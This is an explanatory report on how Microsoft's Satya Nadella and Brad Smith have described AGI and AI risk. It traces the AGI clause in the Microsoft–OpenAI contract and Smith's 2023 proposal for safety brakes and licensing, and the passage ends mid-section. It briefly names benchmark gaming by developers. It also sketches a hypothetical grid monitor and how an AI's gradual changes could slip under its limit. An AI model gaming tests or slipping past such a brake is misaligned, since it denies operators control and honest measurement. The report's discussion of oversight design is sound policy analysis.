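# How Microsoft's chief executive and president have described AGI and its risks

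## Microsoft's two leading voices on AI and the terms they use

Microsoft is the American company that makes Windows and Office. It also sells cloud computing through Azure and owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Since 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, have spoken repeatedly in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, and about the harm that very capable AI might cause. Nadella has talked mostly about whether AGI is a useful idea and what AI does for the economy. Smith has talked mostly about law, particularly what governments should require of the companies that build and run such systems.

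This report examines what Nadella and Smith each claimed, whether their arguments hold up, and why both changed their tone in 2026, when Nadella began taking AGI more seriously and Smith began to sound more alarmed. It also examines how much of what they said can be explained by Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Until April 2026, the arrival of AGI would have cut back Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology under that contract.

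### Nadella and Smith

Nadella joined Microsoft in 1992, became chief executive in February 2014 and added the post of chairman in June 2021, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators. Before 2014 he ran its search and advertising business, then its server software, then its cloud division. He is now responsible for the whole company, including how much it spends on data centers and which AI developers it backs, so investors and customers hear his comments on AGI as a view on where Microsoft's money is going.

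Smith is a lawyer who joined Microsoft in 1993. He once managed its European legal group from Paris, and he served as general counsel from 2001 to 2015. He became president in 2015 and vice chair in 2021. He handles legal affairs, regulation and relations with governments, whereas the president of many American companies runs daily operations. Judson Althoff, chief executive of Microsoft's commercial business since October 2025, is responsible for sales. Because of Smith's role, his statements about AI risk often end in a proposal for legislators.

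Neither man builds AI models; Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, leads that work. Their forecasts therefore carry no special technical authority. However, Microsoft has more access to the inner workings of OpenAI, a leading AI developer, than most outsiders do. Nolan (2025) reported in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that terms the two companies agreed in October 2025 required OpenAI to share many of its research techniques with Microsoft. The terms excluded the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of anything OpenAI still classed as research.

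### Microsoft's money in OpenAI and in AI generally

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019. By June 30, 2026, Microsoft had committed $13.0 billion to it and paid $11.9 billion of that. Press accounts, including Nolan's, often say $13 billion or more has already been spent, but the annual report is more reliable.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a company that can issue ordinary shares, leaving Microsoft with a 27% stake that Nolan valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI then raised more money from others, and by the end of June 2026 Microsoft's stake had fallen to about 25%.

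Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, which is also a very large customer. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the portion of OpenAI's own sales that it passes on to Microsoft. This was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue and roughly twice the total cash Microsoft had put into OpenAI. OpenAI still owed another $6.0 billion at the end of the year. The shareholding also affects Microsoft's reported profit. It produced a loss of $4.8 billion in the year to June 2025 and a gain of $6.5 billion the year after, though most of the gain was an accounting effect of OpenAI's restructuring.

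Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI looks much heavier when measured against its AI sales alone. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of the company's filings that produced the 70% estimate. That estimate depends on which sales are counted as AI sales, so it is less certain than the figures in the annual report. Microsoft has meanwhile invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in its July results statement (Microsoft, 2026).

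The rest of the company sells software and computing power, and most of the profit comes from offices. Microsoft took in $331.8 billion in the year to June 2026.

| Segment | Main products | Revenue | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and Business Processes | Office software (Microsoft 365), LinkedIn, business applications | $140.0 billion | $83.9 billion |
| Intelligent Cloud | Azure, server software | $137.8 billion | $57.0 billion |
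| More Personal Computing | Windows, Xbox, search advertising | $54.1 billion | $14.4 billion |

AI brings in money in both of the large segments. Azure rents out the machines on which developers train and run their models, and its yearly revenue passed $100 billion for the first time in that period. On the office side, Microsoft counted more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel and the other programs. Growth has since quickened. According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results release, Azure's revenue in the three months to September 2026 was 48% higher than a year earlier. The company has also regrouped its segments, and about five-sixths of its revenue now falls under the heading "Agents and Infra". (An agent is an AI program that carries out a task of many steps on its own.)

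At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had committed to buy $194.1 billion of goods and services, mainly for data centers, and owed $443.5 billion in future lease payments on data centers, offices and equipment. With those obligations, Microsoft needs customers to believe that AI is useful enough to buy and safe enough to run.

Microsoft does not obviously need AGI. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella said AI work was "manna from heaven" for companies that run computing on a global scale, because it consumes so much of what they sell. He also expected no single developer to take the whole market, since corporate buyers insist on several suppliers. Both points suit Microsoft, which can earn money from whichever model its customers choose. A sudden breakthrough that put one developer far ahead of the rest would suit it less, unless that developer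 was OpenAI and Microsoft's rights survived. Nadella therefore has a commercial reason to play down AGI as a decisive moment, so his arguments need careful checking, though they may still be right.

### AGI, superintelligence and the other terms

AGI has no agreed definition. The definition above, AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, is close to ordinary usage. OpenAI's charter, its published statement of aims, is stricter, requiring AGI to be highly autonomous and to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nolan paraphrased OpenAI's public definition differently, as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better, so matching human performance would be enough.

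Suppose a developer releases a system that does every kind of desk work, from bookkeeping to programming, exactly as well as a competent employee, but cannot do physical work. Suppose too that desk work makes up 45% of the value of all the work in the economy (an invented figure). Whether this system is AGI depends on the definition. It is AGI in the ordinary sense, because it does the intellectual work that people do. It is also AGI by Nolan's wording, since matching people on cognitive tasks is enough. It is not AGI by the charter's wording, for two separate reasons: it equals people without outperforming them, and desk work is less than half of the valuable work. It would also fail Nadella's proposed test, which judges AI by whether the economy grows at about 10% a year, at least until enough firms were using it.

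In the interview with Patel, Nadella pointed to a further difficulty, that the work itself keeps changing. If software takes over sorting a manager's email, the manager moves on to judging the few drafts it has picked out, which is a new intellectual task. A definition that refers to "the work people do" therefore has to specify a date, since a system could do everything an office did in 2025 and still leave people plenty to do in 2030. One can reply that a sufficiently general system would learn the new tasks too, probably faster than the manager, so the changes in work would not matter. Whether one accepts this reply depends on how general one thinks a system must be to count as AGI.

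Superintelligence refers to AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, whereas AGI need only match them or do somewhat better. Executives and reporters often use the two words interchangeably, which can change what a forecast means. Someone who rules out superintelligence within a year leaves open whether AGI might arrive in that time, but ruling out AGI also rules out superintelligence, because any AI that far exceeded people would already qualify as AGI.

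A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier model of 2023 is therefore unremarkable by 2026, and a law that covers frontier models will cover different systems every year unless its drafters set a fixed criterion, such as the amount of computation used in training.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare scores from different months and companies, but developers can also tailor their models to the test. They can train a model on very similar problems, or the benchmark problems themselves can leak into the training data. In either case, the score rises more than the model's usefulness does. This weakness is the basis of Nadella's complaint about "benchmark hacking".

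Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale, with human extinction as the extreme case. The term excludes fraud, biased hiring software and lost jobs, however serious they are for the people they affect. An executive who talks at length about "AI risk" may mean only harms like these, so it matters which kind a statement is about.

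### Whether either man has put a number on the danger

Some prominent people in AI have published a probability of catastrophe, which insiders half-jokingly call "p(doom)". The number is a degree of belief. Nobody can calculate it the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, because there are no past cases. Someone who says 10% means roughly that the disaster seems as likely to them as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

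A risk estimate means little unless it specifies the event and the period. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is higher, but it covers a vaguer and probably much wider range of outcomes, so it does not show that he is more worried than Hinton. Estimates can also assume different things, such as whether AGI gets built or whether governments step in.

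Supporters of publishing a number argue that it commits the speaker. If it rises from 5% to 20% in two years, everyone can see the change and ask why. A number also allows a rough comparison with costs. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a person who accepts the 1% will find it hard to call an expensive precaution absurd. Critics answer that the precision is false, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting events of this kind, and that people tend to treat a guess as a finding as others repeat it.

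Neither Nadella nor Smith appears to have given a figure for the risk. That is not evidence that either thinks it is low. If the chief executive of a listed company named a figure, shareholders, regulators and opposing lawyers would soon quote it back, which may be reason enough to keep quiet.

Readers can only infer what the two men believe from their arguments, forecasts and policy proposals, which are imperfect evidence. Someone who forecasts that a system will not exist within a year may still expect it to be dangerous when it comes. Proposing a safety law suggests that a person thinks preventing the danger justifies some burden, but it does not show how large a burden, and companies sometimes support regulation because it would burden their competitors more.

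## The contract clause that gave AGI legal consequences, 2019 to April 2026

For almost seven years, whether AGI existed was a legal question for Microsoft because its contract with OpenAI included terms that depended on AGI. These terms, which commentators call the AGI clause, date from 2019. The two companies rewrote them in 2023 and October 2025, and apparently dropped them in April 2026.

The companies announced some of the terms, and a lawsuit made the 2019 contract public in 2026. Other terms, including the threshold of about $100 billion in profits, come from reporters who cited documents or people involved. The press accounts differ on some points, some of which affect what the clause would have done.

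### What Microsoft agreed to in 2019

Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, worth $1 billion, on July 22, 2019. OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. OpenAI (2019) said it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The deal as announced gave Microsoft no claim on AGI itself.

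In an interview with Fortune (2019), Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder who signed the announcement, described licensing as optional for OpenAI and said the company would refuse to license even pre-AGI technology if doing so conflicted with its mission. If the contract gave OpenAI that much freedom, the AGI limit hardly mattered, because OpenAI could withhold any technology. The limit became important as Microsoft's rights grew firmer. By 2025 the companies were describing Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property as exclusive.

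The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person could. The contract used a different definition, which became public in 2026 during a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost word for word the definition in the charter.

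The wording is good enough for a mission statement, but it leaves the parties to a contract a lot to argue about. "Most" work could mean most jobs or most of the pay. In a hypothetical economy where 60 workers earn $30,000 a year and 40 earn $100,000, a system that outperforms only the 40 better-paid workers covers a minority of the jobs but 69% of the wages ($4.0 million out of $5.8 million). It would count as AGI only if "most" refers to pay. The definition also leaves open whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones, and how long a system must work without supervision to be "highly autonomous".

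Some Microsoft executives at the time thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" and did not want to sign it, according to Futurism's summary of a 2025 Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft accepted it because the company was so far behind in AI in 2019. The pressure for the clause came from OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit meant to develop AGI for everyone's benefit and then needed an investor's money. According to the Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI insisted on the AGI limit when it took Microsoft's $1 billion.

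### OpenAI's board as the judge

Because the definition was so loose, much depended on who applied it. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's public position was that its nonprofit parent's board would determine when the company had "attained AGI".

There was a reasonable case for giving the board this power, because the nonprofit's duty was to its mission and not to shareholders. Microsoft, by contrast, would have had a strong incentive to keep denying that AGI had arrived. However, the board also controlled a business that would gain from a declaration, since OpenAI could then keep its most valuable technology. Microsoft had no control over the board, as became obvious when the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 (the directors reinstated him within days).

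Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, a blog post collecting the successive wordings, software developer Willison (2026) summarized the effect as making Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* summarizes a narrower account from The Wall Street Journal, in which reaching AGI would let OpenAI limit Microsoft's access to its future technology.

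The narrower version fits the 2019 phrase "pre-AGI technologies" better. Under it, if OpenAI had released models A and B and the board had then declared model C to be AGI, Microsoft would have kept A and B but had no right to C or anything after it. The two versions might soon have had much the same effect, because customers who could get C from OpenAI would quickly lose interest in A and B.

Microsoft may not have been able to stop this. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine, in a passage that Willison quotes, imagined the board declaring AGI, paying the investors their capped return and saying goodbye. The investors would have "no legal recourse" because they had agreed to those terms. Levine was joking, at least in part. The Journal reported, according to Futurism, that Microsoft could sue but that the case might drag on for a long time. If it took two or three years, Microsoft would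 be selling older models than its competitors unless a judge ordered OpenAI to keep sharing, and it could lose much of the business even if it won the case.

### The $100 billion condition added in 2023

In 2023 Microsoft committed another $10 billion to OpenAI, much of it in computing rather than cash. The new agreement also made AGI harder to declare. The Information, a technology news site, reported the change in December 2024, and Willison quotes the key sentence. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors. Later press reports call this condition "sufficient AGI".

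The phrase "maximum total profits" refers to the unusual cap OpenAI then placed on what investors could earn. For the earliest backers the cap was 100 times their investment, as Fortune reported in 2019, so someone who put in $10 million could make up to $1 billion. Once OpenAI had paid everyone up to the cap, further profits would belong to the nonprofit. The $100 billion is therefore roughly the amount at which OpenAI would have finished paying its early investors, and is unrelated to any measure of intelligence.

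Evidence from Musk's lawsuit suggests that most of that money would have gone to Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 included a $92 billion target. According to California Insider, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave this as the expected overall return on a $13 billion investment. No published document ties the $92 billion to the $100 billion in the AGI clause, but the amounts are close, date from the same year and both describe what early investors could receive.

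If the connection is real, the $100 billion profit threshold would have risen each year, quite possibly faster than OpenAI's ability to earn. The memo's target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it. Ignoring inflation, the target would go from $92 billion to $110 billion after one 20% increase and $191 billion after four. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the court that the amount would more than double in less than four years.

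The profit condition is an odd definition of AGI. If several companies developed systems that could do most human work, competition might push prices so low that none of them earned $100 billion, even while the technology transformed the economy. A dominant but narrow product could earn that much without being AGI in any ordinary sense. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors. It prevented OpenAI from taking Microsoft's money, building something valuable with it and cutting Microsoft off before it earned a return.

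A separate restriction limited Microsoft's own research. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* described it as a ban on pursuing AGI without OpenAI, and The Decoder, a German AI news site, wrote that such work had been barred until 2030. The companies indirectly confirmed the restriction when they lifted it in October 2025. While it lasted, Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's AGI and was not free to build its own.

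| Term in force after 2023 | Who decided | Trigger | What Microsoft could lose | How it could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | OpenAI's nonprofit board | A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Rights to AGI and later technology | Sue OpenAI |
| Sufficient AGI (from press reports) | OpenAI, by the Journal's account | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Access to future technology | Sue OpenAI |
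| Ban on building AGI (from press reports) | No decision needed | None; it applied until 2030 | Freedom to develop AGI without OpenAI | Negotiate a new contract |

Press accounts differ on whether a system had to meet both definitions of AGI or only one. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarizes The Information's report, presents the profit requirement as an addition to the usual definition, so both would apply. Futurism, following the Journal, wrote that OpenAI "could also declare" sufficient AGI, which sounds more like an alternative. The Information wrote that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems had the required earning ability, which favors the view that both conditions had to hold. Requiring both is also the only arrangement that would have given investors much protection, since the board could otherwise have cut Microsoft off with a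 finding of AGI alone.

According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If so, the clause mainly threatened Microsoft's access to technology developed after 2030, and declaring AGI in 2025 would have done less immediate harm than the Journal's reporting implies.

### A model that outperforms experts but loses money

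Suppose OpenAI had built a model in 2024 that worked on its own for weeks at a time and outperformed experts at most paid work, whether one counts jobs or wages. Suppose also that customers paid $30 billion a year for it while it cost $40 billion a year to run. (All of these figures are invented.)

The model meets the charter's definition of AGI, which the 2019 contract also uses and which does not require a profit. Under the 2019 terms, the board could have declared AGI the same day, and Microsoft would have had no right to the model.

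The loss matters under the 2023 terms. Many summaries of the clause imply that OpenAI must actually have made the money. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, for example, put the threshold at the point "when AI generates $100 billion in profits". On that reading the model fails, because it earned nothing and lost $10 billion a year. The Decoder read the condition similarly, saying the target could be many years off because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

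But the wording The Information quoted requires only the *ability* to generate the profits, so the reason for the loss matters. Suppose OpenAI was charging low prices to win customers. If it doubled the price and a quarter of the customers left, revenue would rise to $45 billion and running costs would fall to $30 billion, leaving a profit of $15 billion a year, or $105 billion over seven years. OpenAI could argue that the model already had the required ability and that its losses were a business decision.

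Suppose instead that each task takes $8 worth of computing and no customer will pay more than $6. The model loses the same $10 billion a year, but raising the price would drive customers away. It cannot generate $100 billion, or any profit, so it fails that condition on either reading. It would still be AGI by the charter's definition. If both conditions had to hold, Microsoft would have kept its rights to a model that did most work better than people do.

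In the low-price case, the outcome depends on a forecast of prices, costs and competition over several years, and no time limit appears in the press accounts. OpenAI's and Microsoft's accountants would have produced different forecasts. The dollar figure made the clause look more precise, but the parties could have disagreed about "ability" almost as easily as about "most economically valuable work".

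### The 2025 dispute

By mid-2025 the clause had become a serious obstacle in talks between the companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that the negotiations were acrimonious and that Microsoft was fighting hard to stop OpenAI from limiting its access. According to Slashdot's summary of the coverage, OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, while Nadella had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in a podcast that February.

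OpenAI's executives had discussed releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer and declaring that AGI had arrived, according to the Journal's sources as relayed by Futurism. This would have been a weak case under the contract's definition, because programming, though well paid, is nowhere near most economically valuable work. OpenAI could have made the better argument that an agent able to write any software can also automate much other office work, but it would then have had to show that the agent outperformed people at those jobs. The reported profit condition would have been a further obstacle.

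Even a weak claim to have reached AGI could help OpenAI in negotiations, because Microsoft could not be sure how a court would read the definition, and a declaration would have disrupted its business even if it was eventually overturned. Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI was seeking its agreement to the restructuring of the for-profit arm. So neither side had much to gain from a court fight. Microsoft would have preferred to remove the clause altogether, according to Futurism, but did not achieve this in 2025.

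On September 11, 2025, the companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding and said they were still working on a final contract (Microsoft, 2025). Their statement did not mention AGI.

### The October 2025 agreement and its expert panel

The final contract followed on October 28. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration, according to OpenAI's published summary (2025). This answered Microsoft's main objection, that OpenAI was both a party to the contract and the judge. But neither Microsoft nor the panel could start the process, however capable the models became, because the panel could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had made.

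The published summary did not specify who would choose the experts, how many there would be, what evidence they would see or how quickly they had to decide. It also did not define AGI or mention the $100 billion, so readers could not tell whether the panel was supposed to assess a system's work, its likely profits or both. The panel's task greatly affects who should sit on it, because people who can judge whether a model outperforms surgeons and engineers are not usually experts on its future earnings.

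The Decoder criticized the companies for making so much money depend on such an unsettled term. It pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the new agreement. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. Judging by the published terms, the criticism is fair. But a contract with a vague term can sometimes work if the parties trust whoever interprets it, and the panel was presumably meant to be an interpreter they could trust.

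The agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose. The 2019 terms had excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the summary did not define.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods for developing models, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Research also included models meant only for research or internal use. For other models, verification would not have ended Microsoft's rights to the architecture, weights and code used to run or adjust them. Microsoft could therefore have kept using OpenAI's released models after AGI, but would have lost access to the methods OpenAI used to make new ones.

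Two financially important terms still depended on AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, including the right to host OpenAI's API on Azure. (Other companies' software uses a model through an API.) OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, although the companies agreed to spread the payments over a longer period. A later news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, gave that share as 20%.

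Under these terms, if OpenAI declared the loss-making model to be AGI and the panel agreed, Microsoft would keep the right to use and sell it through 2032. Microsoft would lose its exclusivity and its access to new research methods, and if the 20% applied to all $30 billion of the model's sales, it would also lose $6 billion a year. The model's losses would not reduce OpenAI's payments, because it owed Microsoft a share of its revenue, not its profit. OpenAI would therefore have had good reason to seek verification, and Microsoft would have had good reason to hope that the panel would refuse.

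Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI, alone or with other partners. The Decoder wrote that this might be the biggest change for Microsoft. The one limit was that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the resulting models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. The companies set these well above the amount used to train the leading models of the time, so the thresholds would not have restricted Microsoft's work at first.

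In return, OpenAI got Microsoft's support for its restructuring and more room to work with others. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing business before any competitor could. However, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

### From "unchanged" in February 2026 to the April agreement

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing, which planned to invest $50 billion. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said the new deals did not change the terms between them (OpenAI, 2026). According to the copy Microsoft published, the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were also unchanged. The clause, including its expert panel, was therefore still in force at the end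 of February.

Two months later, on April 27, the companies announced another agreement, at least the third revision since the start of 2025 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI, while OpenAI would keep paying its share to Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, up to an undisclosed total cap. According to the announcement, which both companies published, these payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

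The announcement did not mention AGI, but observers read those five words as the end of the AGI clause. Under the October terms, the payments depended on technological progress only in that they would stop once the panel verified AGI. If the payments no longer depended on progress, AGI could no longer stop them. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company for its customers, stated that the AGI condition was gone. Willison reached the same conclusion, qualified with "as far as I can tell", and cited a Verge article headlined "The AGI clause is dead". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously called the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause.

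Comparing the two agreements right by right makes their reading more convincing than the phrase does alone.

| Microsoft's right | When it ended under the October 2025 terms | When it ends under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's models and products | 2032, with or without AGI | 2032 |
| Exclusivity, including hosting of the API | AGI | Already over |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI | 2030, subject to a total cap |
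| Access to research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or 2030 if earlier | Not mentioned |

Microsoft immediately gave up its exclusivity, one of the rights it would have lost if OpenAI had reached AGI. In exchange, it got payments that a declaration of AGI could not interrupt. OpenAI gave up the possibility of ending the payments early, but it could now sell through Amazon and others without first persuading a panel that it had reached AGI. If the loss-making model were found to be AGI, Microsoft would still receive its $6 billion a year until 2030 or until OpenAI reached the cap.

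Research access is the only area where the AGI clause might still apply. The phrase about technology progress applies only to the revenue share, and the April announcement did not mention research rights, the expert panel or the computing thresholds. If the AGI condition on research access survived, it could matter only until the end of 2030, when Microsoft's research rights were due to expire anyway.

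## Smith's proposal for safety brakes, May 2023

The safety rules that Smith proposed in 2023 would have applied whether or not AGI had arrived, whereas Microsoft's contract tied its rights to AGI's arrival. He presented the rules in Washington on May 25, along with Microsoft's paper *Governing AI* (2023), for which he wrote the foreword. The second of the paper's five recommendations to governments is to require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and city traffic. A safety brake is a built-in way for people to slow, stop or take back control of such a system.

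Smith compared the idea to older safety devices. In the 1850s many people were afraid of elevators because the cable might break. At a New York fair in 1854, Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own elevator in front of a crowd, and a brake stopped the elevator from falling. In his written testimony to the US Senate in September, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) added that city building codes soon required such brakes. The May paper also mentions circuit breakers, emergency brakes on school buses and collision-avoidance equipment on airplanes.

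Microsoft wanted AI systems to have both automatic protections, like an elevator brake or a circuit breaker, and protections that a trained person operates, like the brake on a bus. But AI is harder to make safe than an elevator. "Unintended behavior" by an AI system could be almost anything, so it is harder to recognize than a broken cable. And an elevator is safe once it stops, but if an AI system running a power grid is stopped, something else still has to run the grid.

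### What the brakes would require

The government would first decide which AI systems needed brakes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recognizes 16 critical sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services, but much of the AI in those sectors would be exempt. A power company's customer-service chatbot, for example, would not need brakes because it does not control the grid. Microsoft suggested starting with systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, work with at least some autonomy and could cause large-scale harm.

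A system would apparently have to meet all four conditions, which would exclude some dangerous systems. A trading program that could crash the stock market affects a large network, runs on its own and could do enormous economic harm, but it handles only data, so the proposal would not require a brake. Smith's testimony further limited the requirement to "highly capable" systems, which might exempt a fairly simple program that could still black out a city. He and Microsoft offered these conditions as a starting point, so regulators could have widened them.

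Developers would then have to design brakes into the chosen systems. Each system would need to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if it began to misbehave. In the paper's foreword, the companies that operate the systems are responsible for this, but in the detailed proposal and Smith's testimony, developers are. Developers are the more sensible choice, because a water company, for example, usually cannot redesign an AI system it buys.

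Operators would test and monitor the system where they use it. A model that works well in a laboratory may behave differently when it controls real pumps. Microsoft wrote that it should be "provable" that people can remain in control at all times. An engineer can show that a switch cuts off an AI system, but it is much harder to prove that a complex system will never make the switch useless. In his testimony, Smith took a more practical approach and asked operators to test their systems periodically and show that they could operate the brakes.

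Finally, these AI systems would be allowed to run only in licensed data centers, whose operators would have a separate way to stop the systems if the first brake failed. A power or water company could get a license for its own data center instead of renting space from a company like Microsoft.

### A brake on an AI system that balances a power grid

Smith often used the power grid as an example, but neither he nor the paper explained in detail how a brake would work there. The following design is hypothetical, and its megawatt figures are invented.

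The supply of electricity on a grid has to match demand from second to second. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current drops below its normal level, which is 60 cycles a second in North America. If it drops far enough, protective equipment starts cutting off customers to prevent a wider blackout.

Suppose an AI system decides how much electricity each power plant in a region should produce. The region is using 20,000 megawatts. A forecast wrongly shows demand falling, so the system orders the plants to cut production by 1,000 megawatts within a minute. Following that order would leave the region 5% short.

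A separate, much simpler program checks every order before it reaches the plants. It blocks any order that would change production by more than 300 megawatts in a minute, so this one trips the brake. The program also disconnects the AI, since a person might take too long to react, and alerts the control room. The supervisor on duty then decides whether to reconnect the AI. The supervisor can also disconnect the AI by hand if they notice a problem the program missed.

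In *Governing AI*, the recording of his speech at the launch, Smith said the power company should be able to slow the model down or turn it off. On this grid, a brake that slowed the model could limit it to changes of 50 megawatts a minute while engineers looked for the fault.

A slower mistake would be harder to catch. Suppose the AI cuts production by 100 megawatts every minute, always staying below the limit. Other plants automatically produce more to make up for it, so at first customers notice nothing. But if those plants have only 600 megawatts of spare capacity, it will run out after six minutes. A better brake would also measure spare capacity and trip when it fell to 300 megawatts, after three minutes. The designers would have to anticipate this failure and many others like it.

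If the power company's own switch failed, the data center could stop the model. The data center's staff can see what their computers are doing but not whether the grid is short of power, so they would need a signal from the power company or an automatic rule that both had agreed on beforehand. Microsoft expected infrastructure operators, data centers and regulators to work together closely, but did not specify the details.

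The proposal also did not specify what would run the grid after the brake was used. The obvious choice is the conventional control software that operators already use, with people supervising it. That software would have to run on computers outside the AI's data center, or one failure could disable both. Staff would also need regular practice. If an AI system had balanced the grid for ten years, few employees might remember how to manage without it, and they might hesitate to use a brake that required them to do so.

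### The other recommendations and the licensing of powerful models

Microsoft's first recommendation was to build on a framework for managing AI risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published four months earlier. Microsoft promised to follow the framework and asked the government to require the same of companies that sold the government AI for important decisions. The third recommendation was to set separate legal duties for application makers, model developers and data center operators. The fourth was to make AI more transparent and give academic and nonprofit researchers better access to it. The fifth was for governments and companies to use AI together against problems such as threats to democracy.

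The licensing proposal is part of Microsoft's third recommendation. Microsoft argued that existing law, such as the ban on racial discrimination in mortgage lending, already covered many applications of AI. It said the most powerful models needed new rules because even their developers could not fully predict what the models would be able to do. Microsoft therefore endorsed the new agency that OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed to Congress the week before, which would license these models.

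The agency would need a way to decide which models were powerful enough to require a license. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure, but Microsoft warned that it would become a less reliable measure of a model's power as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation. The company suggested starting with a computation threshold and soon replacing it with a test of what models can do, though researchers did not yet have a good way to test this.

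| Requirement | What makes it apply | Who has the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety brake | The AI controls critical infrastructure | Developer and infrastructure operator | Build, test and monitor a means of stopping the AI |
| Model license | The model is among the most capable | Model developer | Announce large training runs, assess risks, have insiders and outsiders test the model, monitor it after release |
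| Data center license | The data center runs powerful models or AI that controls infrastructure | Data center operator | Protect the models from theft and attack, check who uses them in sensitive cases, provide a second brake |

A powerful chatbot would therefore need a license even if it controlled nothing. If a power company used the same model to balance its grid, the model would still need a license, and the system controlling the grid would also need a safety brake.

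### The Senate hearing and what became law

On September 12, 2023, Smith testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The two senators had just published an outline for an AI law. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the law would let only licensed companies work on models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Those companies would have to test their models for potential harm before deploying them and disclose any failures afterward.

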